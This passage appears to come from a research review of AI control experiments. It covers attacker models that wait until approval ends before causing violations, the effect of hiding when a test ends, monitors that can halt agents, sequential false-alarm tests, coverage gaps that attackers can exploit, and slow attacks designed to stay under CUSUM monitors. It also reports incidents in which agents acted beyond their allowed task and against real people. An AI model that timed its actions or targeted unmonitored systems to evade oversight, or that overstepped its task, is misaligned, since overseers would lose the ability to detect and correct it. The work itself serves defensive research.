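| Waits, can start every fourth task | 34 | 36 | 94% |

The ranking is roughly what the theory predicts. The AI models did better than the attackers that spread their actions over the whole run, but worse than the best attacker with instructions to wait. The models identified the opportunity but sometimes miscounted or lost track of approval they had already won.

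In the second robot workspace, waiting brought no clear advantage. The attacker that waited caused harmful events in 45% of unchecked tasks, compared with 42% for the one that acted at random. Harmful events occurred in 45% of tasks even without an attack, so the attacks seem to have added little. Waiting helps an attacker only if it can then do much more harm than would happen anyway.

### Hiding the end of the test

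An evaluator could try to keep the time of approval secret. Singh tested this by telling an AI model the general rule for approval but not when approval had happened. Before each task, the model received a hint about whether the assessment was still running. These hints were right 80% of the time, while those in a comparison group were random. After approval, the model had eight unchecked tasks.

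With useful hints, the model's average estimate of the probability that the test was over was 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. With random hints, the average still rose, from 14% to 49%, because the model could reason that the test was more likely to be over as time passed. The model caused 2.07 violations per run with useful hints and 1.41 with random ones.

The difference of 0.67 has a 95% interval of 0.25 to 1.07, but some runs had missing outcomes. If all of those runs are counted in the way least favorable to the finding, the difference falls to 0.28, with an interval that includes zero. A new set of 46 comparisons without missing outcomes after approval gave a difference of 0.93. The hints therefore probably helped the attacker, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

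Secrecy also seems to have reduced the harm. At the rate seen in the randomized experiment, an attacker who knew about the approval would cause about four violations in eight tasks. The model with useful hints caused about half as many, and the one with random hints about a third as many. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways. It suggests that hiding the end of a test helps the evaluator, though even the model with random hints did harm.

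### Monitoring that can stop the attacker

The alternative is to keep monitoring after approval. Singh compared three groups of 48 runs, each with up to 24 tasks. The first group had no monitor, the second had a monitor that bet on a single rate of harmful events, and the third had one that spread its bets over many rates. The attacker knew the rule and could see the monitor's current score. An alarm ended the run permanently.

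| Monitor | Violations per run |
|---|---|
| None | 12.00 |
| Bets on one rate | 4.71 |
| Spreads its bets | 3.81 |

Spreading the bets reduced violations by 68% compared with no monitoring. It allowed 0.90 fewer violations than the simpler monitor (95% interval 0.42 to 1.35). Most of the benefit in this short run therefore came from having any monitor that could stop the system. The theory predicts a larger advantage over the simpler monitor in longer runs.

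Much of the reduction came from running fewer tasks. The monitor that spread its bets stopped 45 of its 48 runs, and the average run lasted 12.21 tasks instead of 24. The attacker also caused fewer violations per task, 0.31 instead of 0.50.

The share of the reduction due to each change depends on which we count first. At the original rate of 0.50, running 12.21 tasks instead of 24 would have prevented 5.9 violations, or 72% of the total reduction of 8.2. If we first lower the rate to 0.31 and then shorten the run, the shorter run accounts for 3.7 violations, or 45%. So roughly half to three quarters of the benefit came from doing less work. A shorter run is a good result if the system was under attack, but the company also loses the work the system would have done.

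Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 runs without attacks, but this result is consistent with a false-alarm probability of up to about 6% per run. A company that runs thousands of agents would need a much more precise estimate before letting such a monitor shut them down.

The theory also guarantees less in a short run. In earlier AgentDojo experiments, Singh used a reference rate of 16.8%, the highest rate reasonably consistent with no violations in 20 honest tasks. With that rate and α = 5%, the bound for 24 tasks allows about ten excess violations, but an unmonitored attacker who succeeds half the time would cause only about eight. The low number of violations in a run of this length is therefore an experimental result that the proof alone would not have ensured.

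More data on honest behavior would help. With a reference rate of 16.8%, a monitor treats about four violations in 24 tasks as normal. The same calculation using the 191 honest tasks from the randomized experiment would give a rate of about 1.9%, or about half a violation in 24 tasks.

### Turning scores into a running test

Singh's monitor is told after each task whether it ended in a violation. Most AI monitors have only a score for how suspicious or promising something looks. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns such scores into a sequential test with a limited false-alarm rate.

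Their method starts with a verifier, which is a model that scores each step of an agent's work. A simple statistical model then estimates from all the scores so far how likely the agent is to finish the task correctly. Suppose 60% of runs succeed in general, but the scores in the current run suggest a 30% chance. The evidence for failure is then

(0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 3.5,

which means that these scores are 3.5 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. If the estimated chance drops to 5%, the ratio rises to 28.5.

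If these ratios were exact, the monitor could use the earlier betting rule, with its threshold of 20 for α = 5%. They are only estimates, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold using a separate sample of successful runs. They record the highest ratio that each run reached and place the threshold near the top of these values. Using each run's highest ratio accounts for the monitor checking after every step.

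Showing that a false-alarm rate is low requires many successful runs. If the designer accepts a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds the target, the minimum numbers of runs are as follows.

| Target false-alarm rate per run | Successful runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six data sets with three agents. It controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than the alternatives they tried. Stopping hopeless runs early also saved computing. In one data set, the agent kept up to 90% of its original accuracy while processing and producing 80% as much text.

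E-valuator addresses agents that make mistakes and was not tested against an adversary. Its limit on false alarms would still hold against one, because that limit depends only on how successful runs behave. But the method learns to detect failures from past examples, and an attacker can behave differently, so the detection probability would no longer hold. An agent that completes the user's task correctly but does something harmful on the side would also count as successful, so a security monitor would need examples labeled differently.

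The test also restarts with each run, so it can add up weak evidence within a run but not across runs. This limits its use against an attacker who spreads harm over many runs.

### What a developer would have to show

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and check their safety claims. In November 2026 it announced a trial at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months there and may publicly explain the limits of their access.

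*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims about monitoring that evaluators should check. The first three are that monitors watch every setting in which the company uses its agents internally, that they would notice if an agent began to operate outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The third matters because companies often build monitors from their own internal models.

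Coverage is particularly important against an attacker who can choose where to act. Suppose a monitor covers 95% of a company's systems and misses 0.2% of the attacks on them. If attacks are spread at random across all the systems, about 5.2% go unnoticed. If the attacker knows which systems have no monitor and attacks only those, every attack goes unnoticed. Lowering the monitor's miss rate would barely help in either case, because almost all the missed attacks are on systems it doesn't cover.

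The claim about capability cannot be tested as worded because it doesn't specify an attacker, a time limit or a false-alarm rate. The AISI results suggest that the choice of attacker alone could change the answer by a factor of a hundred. A testable version might be that the monitor detects at least 90% of attacks by a specified test team within an hour, while flagging at most one harmless session in 1,000.

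A time limit is necessary because a monitor can detect an attack too late. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, recommends that companies report how long they take to detect an attack and what share of agents' output they monitor.

The figures from the Claude Mythos 5 incident show how a low detection probability per action delays detection. If the monitor flagged each action independently, the first flag would come on average after about 100 actions at a rate of 1% and after two at a rate of 50%. For an agent that acts every ten seconds, those delays are about 17 minutes and 20 seconds, respectively. The flags were probably not independent, since the same misleading reasoning appeared repeatedly, so the delay could have been longer. Anthropic's analysis was also retrospective, and a monitor that reads the record only after a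 session ends adds the rest of the session to the delay.

In August 2026, AISI reported an incident of this kind in one of its own cybersecurity tests. Agents had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. Tighter access limits how quickly an agent can do harm, and real-time monitoring limits how long it can continue.

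Any measured rate may also go out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A monitor that passed a test with one model would therefore need to be tested again with the next.

### Slow attacks over thousands of sessions

The experiments differ in how much freedom they gave the attacker, how long they ran and what they measured about false alarms.

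| Experiment | Attacker's choice of pace | Length | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin and colleagues | None | One session | Not reported |
| Singh, randomized comparison | Fixed: waits, then attacks | Four tasks after approval | No monitoring after approval |
| Singh, hidden approval | Free | Eight tasks after approval | No monitoring after approval |
| Singh, continued monitoring | Free, with the score visible | Up to 24 tasks | 0 in 48 runs |
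| Sadhuka and colleagues | No attacker | One run | Limit set by the user |

Only the experiment with continued monitoring lets the attacker choose its pace, uses a monitor that adds up evidence and includes a check on false alarms, but it is too short to test the main prediction about slow attacks. Against a CUSUM with one false alarm per 10,000 checks, the most damaging steady attack lasts about 2,300 checks, nearly a hundred times as long as Singh's runs. None of these experiments shows whether the damage from such an attack grows with the square root of the time between false alarms.

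*Attack Selection in Agentic AI Control Evaluations Meaningfully Decreases Safety* reports that an attacker that chooses when to act is much harder to catch than one that attacks indiscriminately. Timing is only part of choosing a pace, however, because an attacker can also make each act smaller.

A longer test need not be very expensive. Researchers could have a monitor score many ordinary sessions and a set of planted violations of different sizes, then combine the stored scores into artificial histories with fast and slow attacks. They could then measure the damage before each alarm at the same false-alarm rate. A hundred slow attacks of 2,300 sessions each would require 230,000 scores, while OpenAI's system has reviewed tens of millions of sessions. Keeping the ordinary sessions in their original order would also show whether the monitor's errors are independent, as most of the theory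 assumes, or drift over time.

Stored scores can't show how an attacker would react to the monitor, so live tests would still be necessary. It is also uncertain whether current AI agents could carry out a plan over thousands of sessions. In Singh's robot experiments, the AI models received a summary of what had happened so far and still lost track within 40 tasks. An agent with better records, or a person directing many agents, might not lose track.
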